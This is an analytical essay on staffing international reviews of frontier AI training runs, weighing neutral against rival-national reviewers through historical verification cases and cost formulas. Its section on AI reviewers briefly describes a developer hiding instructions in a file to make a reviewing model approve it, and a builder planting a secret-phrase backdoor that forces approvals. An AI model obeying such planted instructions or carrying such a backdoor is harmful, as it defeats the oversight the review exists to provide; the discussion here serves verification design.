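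In ski jumping, the other judges on the panel compensated for a colleague's favouritism, whereas in figure skating they appeared to trade votes and form blocs. Judges' career incentives may explain the difference. Mother Jones' *Figure Skating Is Hopelessly Corrupt* (2014) quotes Zitzewitz as saying that the international ski federation picks its own Olympic judges and chooses the least biased, while national skating federations pick theirs and choose the most biased. Skating judges were more biased at minor events, perhaps to show their federations that they were reliable.

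A neutral government that wanted chips or a trade deal could press a reviewer it had nominated to take sides, so it matters who appoints the reviewers and who can end their careers. A nominally neutral judge described this kind of pressure at the 2002 Winter Olympics, where a Russian pair narrowly beat a Canadian one. The Christian Science Monitor's *How biases can help with decisions* recounts that the French judge, Marie-Reine Le Gougne, said her country's skating federation had pressed her to favour the Russians. The alleged reward was a Russian vote for French ice dancers. She later withdrew the story.

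Judges from some countries also show less favouritism than judges from others. A later analysis of ski jumping, described by Science Norway, found a bias of 0.22 points among one country's judges, which is sizeable because the scores for a single jump typically vary by only about 0.3 points. The bias was larger among judges from countries that score badly on an international index of perceived corruption. Switzerland and Singapore both do very well on that index, which is a modest argument for using their reviewers, but the same argument applies equally to reviewers from Denmark, which is a NATO member and so not neutral.

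### When a biased reviewer is easier to believe

A fair verdict is of little use if neither government believes it. *Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd, 2003) models a dispute with a mediator and concludes that a party should sometimes trust a biased mediator more than an unbiased one.

In the model, party 1 is content with the status quo, while party 2 may be ready to fight to change it or may be bluffing. A go-between has imperfect evidence about which is true and advises party 1, which then decides how much to offer. She faces no penalty for lying, so party 1 has to consider whether she would give the same advice if it were false. If she only wants peace, she will always warn that party 2 is ready to fight, because the warning leads to a bigger offer and makes war less likely. Party 1 knows this and ignores her. It can believe the same warning from someone who shares its interests, because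 that person would not want it to give anything up unnecessarily.

The condition is simplest when the advice decides between no concession, which leaves party 1 with a share s, and a full concession, which leaves it with a smaller share p. Write b for the value the go-between puts on party 1's share and c for what a war would cost her. Let h₁ be the probability, in her view, that party 2 is bluffing when her evidence points that way, and h₂ the probability when it points the other way. She will be truthful in both cases if

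c(1 − h₁)/h₁ ≤ b(s − p) ≤ c(1 − h₂)/h₂

An unbiased go-between has b = 0, so she fails the left-hand condition unless she is certain or a war would cost her nothing. If c is 1, h₁ is 80% and h₂ is 20%, then b(s − p), her stake in party 1's success, must lie between 0.25 and 4. Below that range she would raise false alarms to keep the peace, and above it she would hide a real danger of war. If better evidence raised h₁ to 99%, the minimum would fall to about 0.01, so a well-informed go-between needs hardly any bias.

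Kydd uses the Falklands crisis of 1982 as an illustration. The American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, told Argentina's military rulers that Britain would fight for the islands. The warning was true, but they did not believe it, and Haig sympathized with the British. In 1999 Slobodan Milošević, the Yugoslav president, gave way to NATO over Kosovo after Russia, which was friendly to him, warned of a ground invasion. NATO had already been bombing for weeks, so the warning may not have been what changed his mind.

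The staff of a review body could resemble Kydd's peace-loving mediator. If they reported that a Chinese developer was cheating, the treaty might collapse and they would lose their jobs. Washington might therefore discount a clean report from them. It would more readily believe one from an American reviewer, who would have been glad to find a problem. For the same reason, Beijing would believe a Chinese reviewer who found nothing wrong with an American run. But if either reviewer reported cheating, hardly anyone in the accused country's capital would believe it.

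But Kydd's unbiased go-between lies because she wants peace, not because she is neutral. A neutral reviewer who cared mostly about being right would have no such motive. Reviewers can also point to a line of code or a test result, while the go-between has only her word. That advantage shrinks if secrecy rules stop them from showing anyone the evidence.

Later researchers have disputed the theory even for mediators. Menninga (2024), in *Bias and balance in civil war mediation*, cites one study concluding that impartial mediators can sometimes reveal information credibly, and another concluding that biased ones should be worse at it. In Menninga's own analysis of civil wars from 1989 to 2005, mediation teams in which each side had a friend were more likely to get an agreement signed, but only when the team was small. This is mildly encouraging for mixed review teams, although mediators do not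 usually have to see the secrets that the two sides are fighting over.

Kydd adds that useful biased go-betweens are rare, because the people who know one side well have often come to share its views. Haig's long association with British officials let him judge British intentions, but it also made the Argentines distrust him. AI reviewers have the same difficulty, because the people who best understand Chinese laboratories have mostly worked in them.

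### What neutral states want for themselves

Neutral governments can also be punished for annoying either power. China froze relations with Norway for six years after the Norwegian Nobel Committee gave the 2010 Peace Prize to the imprisoned Chinese dissident Liu Xiaobo, even though Norway's government did not choose the winner. In August 2025 the United States put a 39% tariff on Swiss goods, and it agreed to cut the tariff to 15% only after months of lobbying and promises of Swiss investment. Either power could respond in the same way against a reviewer's home country if the reviewer refused to approve an important training run, even if the reviewer was formally independent.

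The United States can also put pressure on neutral states by restricting their access to AI chips. A Biden administration rule issued in January 2025 would have limited how many advanced chips Switzerland, Singapore and the Emirates could buy, while exempting 18 close US partners. The Trump administration withdrew it that May, before the limits took effect, but the three countries had seen how easily Washington could reduce their supply. G42, the leading AI company in the Emirates, had already removed Chinese equipment from its systems to reassure its American partners. Beijing might reasonably wonder how often an Emirati reviewer would reject an American training run.

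Singapore has reasons to please both China, its largest trading partner in goods, and the United States, its largest foreign investor. Reviewers from a neutral state who fear both governments can avoid offending either by approving every training run, so they could treat both sides equally and still let dangerous runs through.

Some neutral states could also benefit from what their reviewers would read, because they develop their own models. Swiss public institutions released a large language model called Apertus in September 2025, and the United Arab Emirates has developed a family of models called Falcon. Neither is a frontier model, so their developers have more to catch up on, which could make a leaked method more tempting. A reviewer on leave from ETH Zurich, which helped build Apertus, would return to colleagues working on the same problems.

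### How much a passport predicts

A reviewer's nationality predicts fairly well where a leak would go, but it is a poor guide to whether one will happen. A Chinese reviewer who decides to talk has an obvious buyer and possibly a legal duty to share the information, whereas a Swiss reviewer would have to find a buyer or be approached by one. That difference justifies caution about reviewers who answer to a rival government. Neutral reviewers still need scrutiny, because one with debts, a grudge against an employer or a persuasive new friend may be an easier target.

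A reviewer's citizenship predicts bias best when their own country is under review, and much less well when two other countries are in dispute. Khrushchev exaggerated when he said there are no neutral men, but he was right that a government cannot infer a person's judgement from their country's foreign policy. Even two reviewers from Singapore could differ greatly, so a government would learn more by asking who nominated the reviewer, who will employ them next, where their family lives and what their government is currently trying to get from Washington or Beijing.

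## Can a review be arranged so that nationality matters less?

A reviewer's nationality matters less if governments limit what the reviewer can learn or pass on. This works well when a machine can answer the question, such as whether a container holds plutonium or whether two copies of a program match. It works less well for judging how dangerous a training plan is, because someone who understands the methods still has to look at them. AI systems might be able to do some of that work, but both powers would want to know who built them.

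### A warhead the inspectors could not see

Norway has no nuclear weapons, so under the weapon-states-only rule a Norwegian inspector could not study a British warhead. In 2007 Britain and Norway began to test whether such an inspector could still confirm that a state had dismantled a warhead, without learning its design.

Their main tool was an information barrier, which measures a secret object but gives the inspector only a yes or a no. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) explains that a detector records the gamma rays from a sealed container, software compares them with those of the declared material, and a green or red light shows whether they match. The device then deletes the measurements. Engineers from both countries designed it together, because an inspector who sees only a light has to be sure that the host has not rigged it.

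British and Norwegian teams tried out such an inspection in Norway in 2008 and 2009, reversing their roles so that nobody would come near a real weapon design. The Norwegians played hosts from Torland, a fictional nuclear-armed kingdom, and the British played inspectors from Luvania, which had no nuclear weapons. Torland had ten bombs left and invited Luvania to verify the dismantling of one. Radioactive cobalt stood in for the plutonium.

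The inspectors first checked the rooms for hidden radioactive material and sealed them. They were not allowed to watch the most sensitive work. At agreed points the hosts presented the container that was supposed to hold the bomb's core, and the inspectors tested it with the barrier. They ran ordinary detectors over the other containers to make sure none of them held the core. Each seal carried a dab of glue mixed with glitter, and since glitter settles at random, photographs would show whether anyone had swapped the seal. The hosts covered sensitive equipment, searched the inspectors and read their notes before releasing them.

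The light turned green all four times. The inspectors reported high confidence that the declared bomb had gone through the whole process, and the hosts were satisfied that no secrets had got out. But the hosts had too few staff, so the inspectors at times outnumbered them and could take measurements unsupervised. Some seals peeled off the painted walls, and the vehicles were almost impossible to seal.

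A more basic weakness was that the barrier could confirm that the declared material was present but not that it came from a real bomb. Norway and the United Kingdom call this the initialization problem. A dishonest Torland could have put plutonium in a box, pretended to dismantle a weapon and kept it.

Norwegians played the inspectors on a preparatory visit in December 2010 to a site belonging to Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment. The organisers told the British hosts to put security first and volunteer little. The hosts refused to provide maps and allowed four inspectors at a time into the building, for 75 minutes at most. The Norwegians had thought this limit covered only their time in the room with the container, but they had to spend much of it changing into protective clothing. The UK-Norway Initiative's *The United Kingdom* (2012) reports that they completed their task but had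 little confidence in what they had found. An earlier inspection of the same kind, with a helpful host, had gone much better.

By 2012 the barrier could check whether the ratio of two isotopes in real plutonium was above an agreed threshold. Norway and the United Kingdom wanted a system that gave good evidence of compliance even to states that did not trust each other, but their paper *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) still describes the barrier as a research tool that would be hard to use in practice. In *Exploring the Role of Trust in Verifying Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement* (2016), Allen, Bowen and colleagues drew on simulated inspections with participants from six countries, including Russia and the United States. They expected secrecy to make complete confidence impossible or very hard to reach.

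An information barrier shifts the need for expertise from the inspector to the designer. An inspector can read a green light without knowing how to build a bomb, but the designer had to know which isotopes to measure. For AI, this would ease both the shortage of neutral experts and the fear of leaks, as long as the question has a clear answer. A barrier could check whether a run stays under a limit on computation, or whether the data include a banned file. But nobody knows what to measure to find out whether a new reinforcement-learning method will produce a dangerous model.

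### Reading code on the owner's premises

Software companies have let foreign governments read their secrets directly. In January 2003 Microsoft (2003) announced a programme that let governments review the source code of Windows, and a body authorised by a Russian government agency signed up. Microsoft's *Transparency Centers* lists four sites where officials can do this, in the United States, Ireland, Singapore and Brazil, and Microsoft's *Program Overview* adds a fifth in China. Visits last between a day and two weeks. Officials work on a private network with Microsoft-approved tools, and they can compare individual programs with the versions Microsoft ships.

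These rules make it harder to copy the code, but visitors can still remember what they read. Microsoft can probably accept that risk, because much of the value of Windows lies in its size and in the other software that runs on it. Microsoft also wants to sell to the governments it lets in. An AI developer has more to lose from a visitor who remembers one scoring rule. A reading room therefore eases the staffing problem for the long parts of a training file, which rival nationals could inspect without remembering much, but not for the short ones.

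Britain set up a more permanent arrangement for Huawei, the Chinese company that supplied equipment for British telephone networks. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre opened in Banbury in November 2010 to look for weaknesses in that equipment. Huawei owned the centre and employed its staff, but the staff needed security clearance, and the British government decided who got it.

In 2013 a parliamentary committee questioned whether Huawei's employees could be independent of the company, and recommended that they work instead for GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. But Kim Darroch, the National Security Adviser, argued in the UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013) that employing them at Huawei was the best way to give them full access to its code and engineers. Huawei's confidentiality agreements with its hundreds of suppliers would have hindered outsiders.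 GCHQ could already veto recruits through vetting, and Darroch recommended that it also lead the selection of senior staff.

He also proposed an oversight board, with a chair from GCHQ and a deputy from Huawei. *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019) describes how the arrangement worked in practice. The centre had 38 staff and finished 39 product evaluations in 2018. All staff needed the same clearance level as intelligence service members, and new recruits worked under escort until they got it, which typically took six months. One failed the vetting and had to leave. Both the British government and Huawei's headquarters approved the new building, and outside auditors found no major concerns about the centre's independence.

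So the board was satisfied with the reviewers but not with Huawei's equipment. It could give only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage its long-term risks, because the company's software engineering was poor and had not materially improved since the previous year. The law firm Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019) notes that the board did not blame the defects on interference by the Chinese state. The centre also could not routinely confirm that the code it tested was the code running in British networks. This is much like the initialization problem, and an AI reviewer would face it too.

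The centre shows that a government can rely on reviewers paid by a company from a rival country if the government controls their clearance and somebody else audits them. An AI body could let both powers vet every reviewer, which would make a neutral reviewer easier to accept but recruitment harder. The HCSEC Oversight Board called the pool of available talent small even though only one government did the vetting. If Washington and Beijing each cleared half of the qualified applicants, and their choices were unrelated, a quarter would pass both checks. The real share might be lower, since experience at an American laboratory could reassure one government and worry the other.

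### The neutral data centre

A more ambitious idea is to let tests read the file instead of people. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, call the state under review the Prover and the state checking it the Verifier. For an American training run, these would be the United States and China. Their proposal would work roughly like this:

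1. The two states choose a host country that is not strongly aligned with either, and build a data centre there. A third state or an international institution runs it. Both sides check the hardware and monitor the site, and nothing goes in or out unless both agree.
2. The developer's own data centre, which both sides have also checked, produces cryptographic commitments to its code and data. These work like fingerprints. They do not reveal what is in a file, but they show if anyone changes it later.
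3. The developer sends the encrypted file to the neutral centre, and the Verifier sends its tests. The centre uses confidential computing, a feature of recent AI chips that protects data while the chip is working on them. The tests can then examine the file without either side seeing the other's secrets.
4. Both sides get the results, and the centre deletes the file.
5. If a test raises an alarm, or the Verifier disputes the result, human assessors can look at the parts of the file that the developer agrees to show them.
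6. For each judgement, the assessors send out a single bit, meaning yes or no. Harack and colleagues suggest that they could even use a flag that both sides can see from far outside the building.
7. The assessors may then have to accept a ban on working for any state or major AI company for some years. In extreme cases they might live and work for years in a place with no outside network connection.

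The commitments would help with the problem the Huawei centre could not solve, because they tie the file under review to the code that later runs, but they cannot reveal a run on undeclared chips. The automated tests would ease the fear of leaks, since a Chinese test could examine an American file without a Chinese citizen reading it. American and Chinese engineers would still have to visit the site, but they would inspect chips and cables rather than training methods. The host would not need many AI experts. To stop the host using the centre as leverage, Harack and colleagues suggest several centres in different countries.

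Nationality becomes important again once people read the file. Harack and colleagues point out that an assessor's memory, unlike a computer, can't be verifiably wiped. They doubt that assessors would find much in a huge dataset that their tools had missed. They expect assessors to be more useful with smaller objects that a person can understand, but these are also the easiest to remember.

A work ban would stop an assessor from taking a job with a competitor, but not from talking to one. Isolation would be more effective, but Harack and colleagues think its extreme form is unworkable in most cases. They suggest that assessors read the most sensitive files early in their term and less sensitive ones later, so they can keep working while isolated. A year of isolation might protect a method from a competitor, but not from a newcomer.

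Even one-bit answers can reveal a secret if there are enough of them. Twenty yes-or-no answers can identify one possibility among about a million (2^20 is 1,048,576). A Verifier that wanted to learn a secret setting in the developer's code could test whether the setting is above a certain value, then halve the range with each new test. Norway and the United Kingdom warn of a similar danger, that answers may become sensitive when inspectors combine them. The developer would have to limit the number of tests and check what each one was testing for. It could inspect the visible code, and Harack and colleagues suggest that further tests could check the hidden parts.

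A one-bit verdict also gives an honest developer no idea what to fix. The assessors could explain a refusal to the developer alone, since it already knows what is in the file. But the explanation might reveal something about the Verifier's tests, and the Verifier would have to accept the verdict without seeing the reasons.

Harack and colleagues know of no existing system that fully meets their standard, though they think today's hardware could come close. Someone with physical access to the chips might be able to break confidential computing, and securing the building raises problems with no publicly known robust solution. The tests are at an early stage and would have to improve enormously. They think construction could start immediately, but they accept that the neutral data centre may prove infeasible.

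### Dividing the work

A review body could also split the job between neutral staff and nationals of the two powers. It could do this in three ways, which ease different problems.

| Arrangement | Who reads the file | Main problem it eases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rival experts write the questions | Neutral staff | Neutral staff lack frontier experience |
| Each reviewer gets one part | Neutral and rival reviewers, in pieces | One person could leak everything |
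| A neutral chair decides | Experts from both powers | Bias and deadlock |

If an American company submitted a file, Chinese experts could write questions about it without seeing the file, and neutral staff would look for the answers. The experts might ask, for example, whether any part of the scoring code rewards a model for hiding mistakes. They would have good reason to ask hard questions.

But the neutral staff would still need to understand the code well enough to answer, and the experts might not think to ask about a method they had never seen. A good examiner also asks follow-up questions, and the experts would learn a little more about the file from each answer. In Harack and colleagues' version, software would run the tests and the developer would not see their contents, so the developer could not easily write a file just to pass them.

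Giving each reviewer one part makes a leak less damaging but not less likely. Suppose four reviewers each have an independent 10% chance of leaking their part. The chance that at least one part leaks is 1 − 0.9^4, or about 34%, and the chance that all four leak is 0.1^4, or one in 10,000. The chance of all four leaking would be much higher if several reviewers answered to the same government. If the most valuable secret is a single scoring rule, whoever reviews that part can leak it alone.

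The body could therefore give the compact secrets to neutral staff and let rival nationals check samples of the data or long stretches of routine code. But reinforcement-learning methods are among the compact secrets, and neutral staff usually lack the frontier experience needed to judge them. Splitting the file also makes it harder to see how the parts work together. A data filter and a scoring rule might each look harmless but together produce a dangerous model. In the 2010 exercise in Britain, safety rules split the inspectors between buildings, and the UK-Norway Initiative found that this made it harder for them to communicate and coordinate.

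A neutral chair would help most when American and Chinese experts disagree. If each side always defended its own country's runs, the chair would decide every case. The other side's experts would point out flaws, so the chair would not have to find them all alone. But those experts would need to read the file, so a neutral chair would not reduce the risk of leaks. The losing side might also reject the decision, as Poland and Czechoslovakia did when India chaired the commission on Korean War prisoners.

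The board that oversaw the Huawei centre is a more encouraging example. Its members agreed unanimously on the harsh 2019 report, even though one of them was a senior Huawei executive. But the chair was British, not from a neutral state, and Huawei had a reason to cooperate because it wanted to keep selling to British networks. An AI developer that needed permission to train would have a similar reason to cooperate, but its government might not.

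### AI systems as reviewers

An AI system could offer frontier expertise and, unlike a human reviewer, keep no memory of what it read. Harack and colleagues mention that the Verifier's tests could include AI systems. A Chinese model could read an American training file inside the neutral data centre and return a yes or no, and the centre could then delete everything the model had processed.

AI models may already be good enough for part of this job. In 2026 they do much of the programming at the leading laboratories and a growing share of the research, so they can help a neutral team with code that few of its members could have written. To break into the British AI Security Institute's test network, GPT-6.2 Astra had to find weaknesses that nobody had planted, which is somewhat similar to looking for a forbidden technique in training code.

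Predicting what a training run will produce is harder because, unlike with a break-in, nobody can check the result until after the run. If the developer has invented a method since the reviewing model was trained, the model may have no comparable example. The developer could also hide instructions in the file telling the reviewing model to approve it. People would still have to investigate doubtful cases, but a neutral team might need fewer frontier specialists if a model did most of the reading.

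The reviewing model's nationality would matter too. Its builder could train it to approve any file that contained a secret phrase, and inspectors could not reliably find such a backdoor by examining the weights. China would have little reason to trust an American model's approval of an American run, even if a neutral team operated the model.

A better arrangement would be for each power to use its own model to review the other's files. China would then need to trust only a Chinese model to judge the American file, while the United States would need to be sure that the model could not send the file home. This is mutual inspection, except that a model's memory can be erased afterwards. A power could still train its model to reject too many of its rival's runs. A neutral panel would have to settle those disputes, and its members might need to read the disputed part of the file. Each power would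 also have to send one of its best models to the neutral centre, where a break-in could expose the weights.

A neutral team that wanted its own model could rent an American one, but it could lose access quickly, as foreigners did in June 2026 when an order cut them off from two Claude models. If the team used a model with published weights, it could run the model on its own chips and nobody could take it away. But the company under review could download the same model and keep adjusting its file until it passed. The team could prevent this by training its copy further in secret, if it had the skill. Switzerland's Apertus would avoid dependence on either power, but it is not a frontier model.

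The team could also use one American model and one Chinese model and send any disagreement to human reviewers. Agreement would be reassuring but not conclusive, because both models could miss the same danger, as two human inspectors could. Before relying on either model, the review body could ask engineers from both countries to prepare practice files, some with hidden faults. Neutral staff could then count how many faults each model missed and how many harmless plans it rejected, and check whether it favored files from its own country. Scoring the models would not require frontier experience, but the test would cover only the faults the engineers had thought of.

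## When is excluding rival nationals worth the lost expertise?

Excluding rival nationals makes sense if neutral staff are nearly as good at spotting a dangerous run, or if a leak would do almost as much harm as a dangerous model. Exclusion is hard to justify if a missed danger would be far worse than a leak, and a short formula shows how much worse it would have to be. The numbers used with it here are illustrative, because nobody has data on such reviews.

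### The break-even formula

The formula uses five quantities:

- q is the share of submitted runs that are dangerous.
- H is the harm if the team approves a dangerous run.
- V is the loss from a leak of training details.
- d is the chance that a team spots a dangerous run and refuses it.
- k is the chance that the team leaks the file it reviews.

A team's expected cost per run is qH(1 − d) + kV. The first part is the harm from dangers it misses, and the second is the loss from leaks. A mixed team costs less than a neutral one if

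qH(d_mixed − d_neutral) > V(k_mixed − k_neutral)

The two teams do equally well when

H/V = (k_mixed − k_neutral) / [q(d_mixed − d_neutral)]

In the base case, 5% of runs are dangerous. The mixed team spots 80% of them and the neutral team 50%, but the mixed team leaks 30% of the files and the neutral team 10%. The mixed team is therefore better only if H, the harm prevented by spotting a dangerous run, is more than about 13.3 times V, the harm from leaking all of a run's files (0.2/(0.05 × 0.3) ≈ 13.3).

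If developers submit twenty runs a year, the top of Belfield's estimate, ten runs in a decade would be dangerous. The mixed team would stop eight of them and leak sixty files, while the neutral team would stop five and leak twenty. The mixed team would therefore stop three more dangerous runs but leak forty more files.

At $5 billion per leak, that would be worthwhile if a dangerous run did more than about $67 billion of damage. A model that helped someone start a pandemic could do far more, while one that helped fraudsters might do much less. A broader definition of "dangerous" raises q but lowers the average H, so a government can't change one without changing the other.

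### Changing the numbers

| Change to the base case | The mixed team is better if H is more than |
| --- | --- |
| None | 13.3 times V |
| Training raises the neutral team's d from 0.5 to 0.7 | 40 times V |
| Information barriers cut the gap in leak risk from 0.2 to 0.05 | 3.3 times V |
| Both of these | 10 times V |
| Only 1% of runs are dangerous | 67 times V |
| Half of the leaked secrets would have got out anyway | 6.7 times V |

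Training neutral staff reduces the need for rival nationals, and information barriers make it less risky to include them. Doing both brings the ratio back close to where it started, but both are still useful because the ratio only shows which team is better. Better training would still help a neutral team miss fewer dangerous runs.

The result depends heavily on the gap in skill. If the neutral team's d rose to 0.79, the ratio would be 400. At 0.8, a mixed team that leaked more than the neutral team would never be worth having.

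The last row reflects a point in Toner's (2026) testimony to a US Senate committee. American AI companies are already vulnerable to hacking and disloyal insiders, so Chinese companies may get some of their secrets without help from a reviewer. But if the American companies improved their security, the review could become the easiest way to get those secrets.

A review body could also use different teams for different files. Neutral staff might first pick out the most worrying fifth of the files. If these included four-fifths of the dangerous runs, q among them would be 20%, and showing them to rival nationals would be worthwhile if H were more than 3.3 times V. The neutral team alone would have to catch the remaining dangerous runs.

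### Harmless runs that a competitor blocks

So far, refusing a harmless run has cost nothing. Let f be the chance that a team refuses one, and C the cost of the refusal. The mixed team is then better if

qH(d_mixed − d_neutral) > V(k_mixed − k_neutral) + (1 − q)C(f_mixed − f_neutral)

Wrongful refusals could count for or against rival nationals. If rival reviewers obstruct their competitors, f might be 15% for the mixed team and 5% for the neutral one. With C at half of V, the break-even ratio would then rise from 13.3 to 16.5. But less experienced neutral reviewers might refuse more harmless runs. If f were 5% for the mixed team and 15% for the neutral one, the ratio would fall to 10.2.

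### Leaks that build up

A leak is permanent, whereas a developer can appeal a refusal. If the same method appears in every file reviewed, the chance that it has leaked after n reviews is 1 − (1 − k)^n, where k is the chance of a leak in one review. After three reviews, the chance is 66% for the mixed team and 27% for the neutral one. After ten, it is 97% for the mixed team and 65% for the neutral one.

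Neutral staff therefore mostly delay the leak of a long-lived secret. On average, the first leak would come at about the third review with the mixed team and the tenth with the neutral one. The value of the delay depends on how long the method stays useful. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) write in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the research organisation RAND, that some innovations give an advantage for only weeks, while others might stay valuable for years. A developer making two frontier runs a year would take five years to reach ten reviews, and few methods would stay secret that long anyway. Under a treaty with a low reporting threshold, the developer might reach ten reviews in months.

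In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) warns that a state also has to allow for what a rival might later infer from stored data with better tools. The tenth review could therefore be more damaging than the first, but the formula treats them alike.

A review body that started with neutral staff could admit rival nationals later, but excluding them after a leak would not undo it. This favors starting with neutral staff when the two options seem about equally good. The argument is weaker if a dangerous model that those staff missed could also do permanent harm.

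### Reviews that change what developers submit

The share of dangerous runs may depend on who reviews them, because a developer that expects to get caught may not try to hide anything. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that agree to pause frontier AI. In Gan's example, keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country. Cheating is worth 3.2 if it succeeds, but only 1.0 if the other side finds out in time. With a chance p of getting caught, cheating doesn't pay if

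1.0p + 3.2(1 − p) ≤ 2.5

This holds once p reaches about 32%, and both teams in the base case exceed that threshold. If the same threshold applied to training files, either team would deter deliberate cheating, and the mixed team's extra skill would matter mainly for catching honest mistakes. If q fell to 2% under both teams, the break-even ratio would rise to 33.

A neutral team that spotted only 20% of dangerous runs would deter nobody. If q stayed at 5% with that team but fell to 2% with the mixed team, the mixed team would be better once H was more than 5.6 times V. The case for including rival nationals is therefore strongest when neutral staff would spot too few dangerous runs to deter cheating.

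The 32% figure is too unreliable to plan around. Gan says that no evidence guides the national values behind the payoffs, and the model leaves out the secrets that monitoring exposes. If successful cheating were worth 10 instead of 3.2, the threshold would be 83%, and neither team would reach it. Deterrence also depends on what happens to a developer caught cheating. If it can correct the file and resubmit it, it loses little by trying. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, leaves open what response would be enough to deter violations.

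### Leaks that reach a third state

The base case does not distinguish leaks to a rival from leaks to a newcomer, though a neutral team may be more likely to cause the second kind. A leak to a newcomer can also become a leak to a rival. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that someone without the computing power to use a method might sell it to someone who has it, so a Swiss reviewer's leak could still reach Beijing.

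Leaks to newcomers can be counted separately, each with the same weight as a leak to a rival. If the chance of one is 10% with the neutral team and 5% with the mixed team, the ratio falls from 13.3 to 10. A leak might also change H. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that revealing rivals' capabilities has two opposing effects on the risk of disaster. A country that learned the race was close might cut corners on safety, while one that learned it was far behind might see less point in rushing.

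### Who bears the loss

Governments and companies could agree on every number and still want different teams, because a leak mainly hurts the developer and its government, while a dangerous model may hurt everyone. A party that suffers a share v of the damage from a leak and a share h of the harm from a dangerous model will prefer the mixed team only if H/V is more than 13.3 × v/h. For an American training file, the positions might look like this.

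| Party | Share of H | Share of V | Prefers the mixed team if H is more than |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone together | 100% | 100% | 13.3 times V |
| American developer | 5% | 100% | 267 times V |
| American government | 20% | 100% | 67 times V |
| Country with no AI developer | 2% | None | Any amount |
| China | 20% | Gains from the leak | Any amount |

If H were 100 times V, the developer would want neutral reviewers, and they would serve its interests best. Everyone else, including the developer's own government, would want the mixed team. China would also like to see the file, so its support for a mixed team would not show that it was worried about the model. For a Chinese file, the two countries would swap positions.

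The first row probably misstates how much the world would lose from a leak, because a Chinese developer may gain some of what the American developer loses. The world's net loss might be much less than V, or more than V if the leak sped up a dangerous race.

In this example, the developer would lose about 0.13V per run from a mixed team and everyone else would gain about 1.4V, so the others could compensate it. Money would work less well for a government that feared losing a military lead, but access to the other side's files might work better if they were worth about as much as what it stood to lose. Some such bargain would be necessary because a treaty needs each government's consent. In Gan's model, the smaller of the two countries' gains from cooperation limits how much monitoring both will pay for, however large the combined gain.

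Daley expects the inspected state to judge access by the worst case, so governments may not weigh average outcomes at all. If Washington assumed that a mixed team would always leak, the break-even ratio would be 60. Daley's example is the test-ban talks of early 1963, when Moscow offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Experts could estimate what three or seven inspections would catch, but politicians had to decide how much doubt to accept.

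### Which numbers have evidence behind them

Some indirect evidence on the skill gap comes from grant review at the US National Institutes of Health. In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), Li found that reviewers were better informed about projects in their own area but also more biased, and that the benefits of expertise slightly outweighed the harm from bias. In a working paper based on almost 100,000 applications, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (2013), Li estimated that removing the influence of reviewers' connections to the projects would lower the quality of the funded research by 2 to 3 percent. That is a small loss compared with the drop from 80% to 50% in the base case. The reviewers also tended to favour work close to their own, whereas a rival national might do the opposite.

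The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a staffing problem closer to that of an AI review body. According to GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, FDA staff and former advisers generally agreed that the agency and industry wanted the same experts. The American Medical Association cites research in which excluding advisers with financial conflicts sharply reduced average expertise. But GAO also thought the FDA could have eased the problem by searching more widely, which gives some support for trying harder to find neutral reviewers before giving up on them.

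Nuclear inspectors can put numbers on both missed detections and false alarms. An IAEA glossary lists 20%, 50% and 90% as common planning levels for the chance of detection, and says the chance of a false alarm is generally set at around 1%. Cochran (2005) notes in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* that the agency's advisers first offered such figures in 1977 as provisional guidelines, not requirements. The IAEA's chance of detection combines the chance of picking a suspect item with the chance of recognising that something is wrong with it. An AI body that read every file would be sure to pick the suspect ones, but it has no instrument for recognising what is wrong with them. Practice files with hidden faults could provide a rough estimate of d for each team.

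There is also a little evidence on V. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that from 2012 to 2023 the computation needed for a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. At that rate, a leak worth six months of progress would be like multiplying a rival's computing power by about 1.7, but some rivals are much further behind than that. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and expresses doubt that copying methods could close a tenfold gap. A single breakthrough could be worth far more than six months of average progress, though, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not estimate the value of any particular theft.

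The only evidence for k is the record of spies and a few known leaks, which can't be used to estimate a rate for treaty reviewers. There is even less evidence for h and q. Gan's main scenario assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe from unrestrained development, and a lower case assumes 25%. Gan says these numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates. Neither figure shows what share of the files a reviewer sees would be dangerous.
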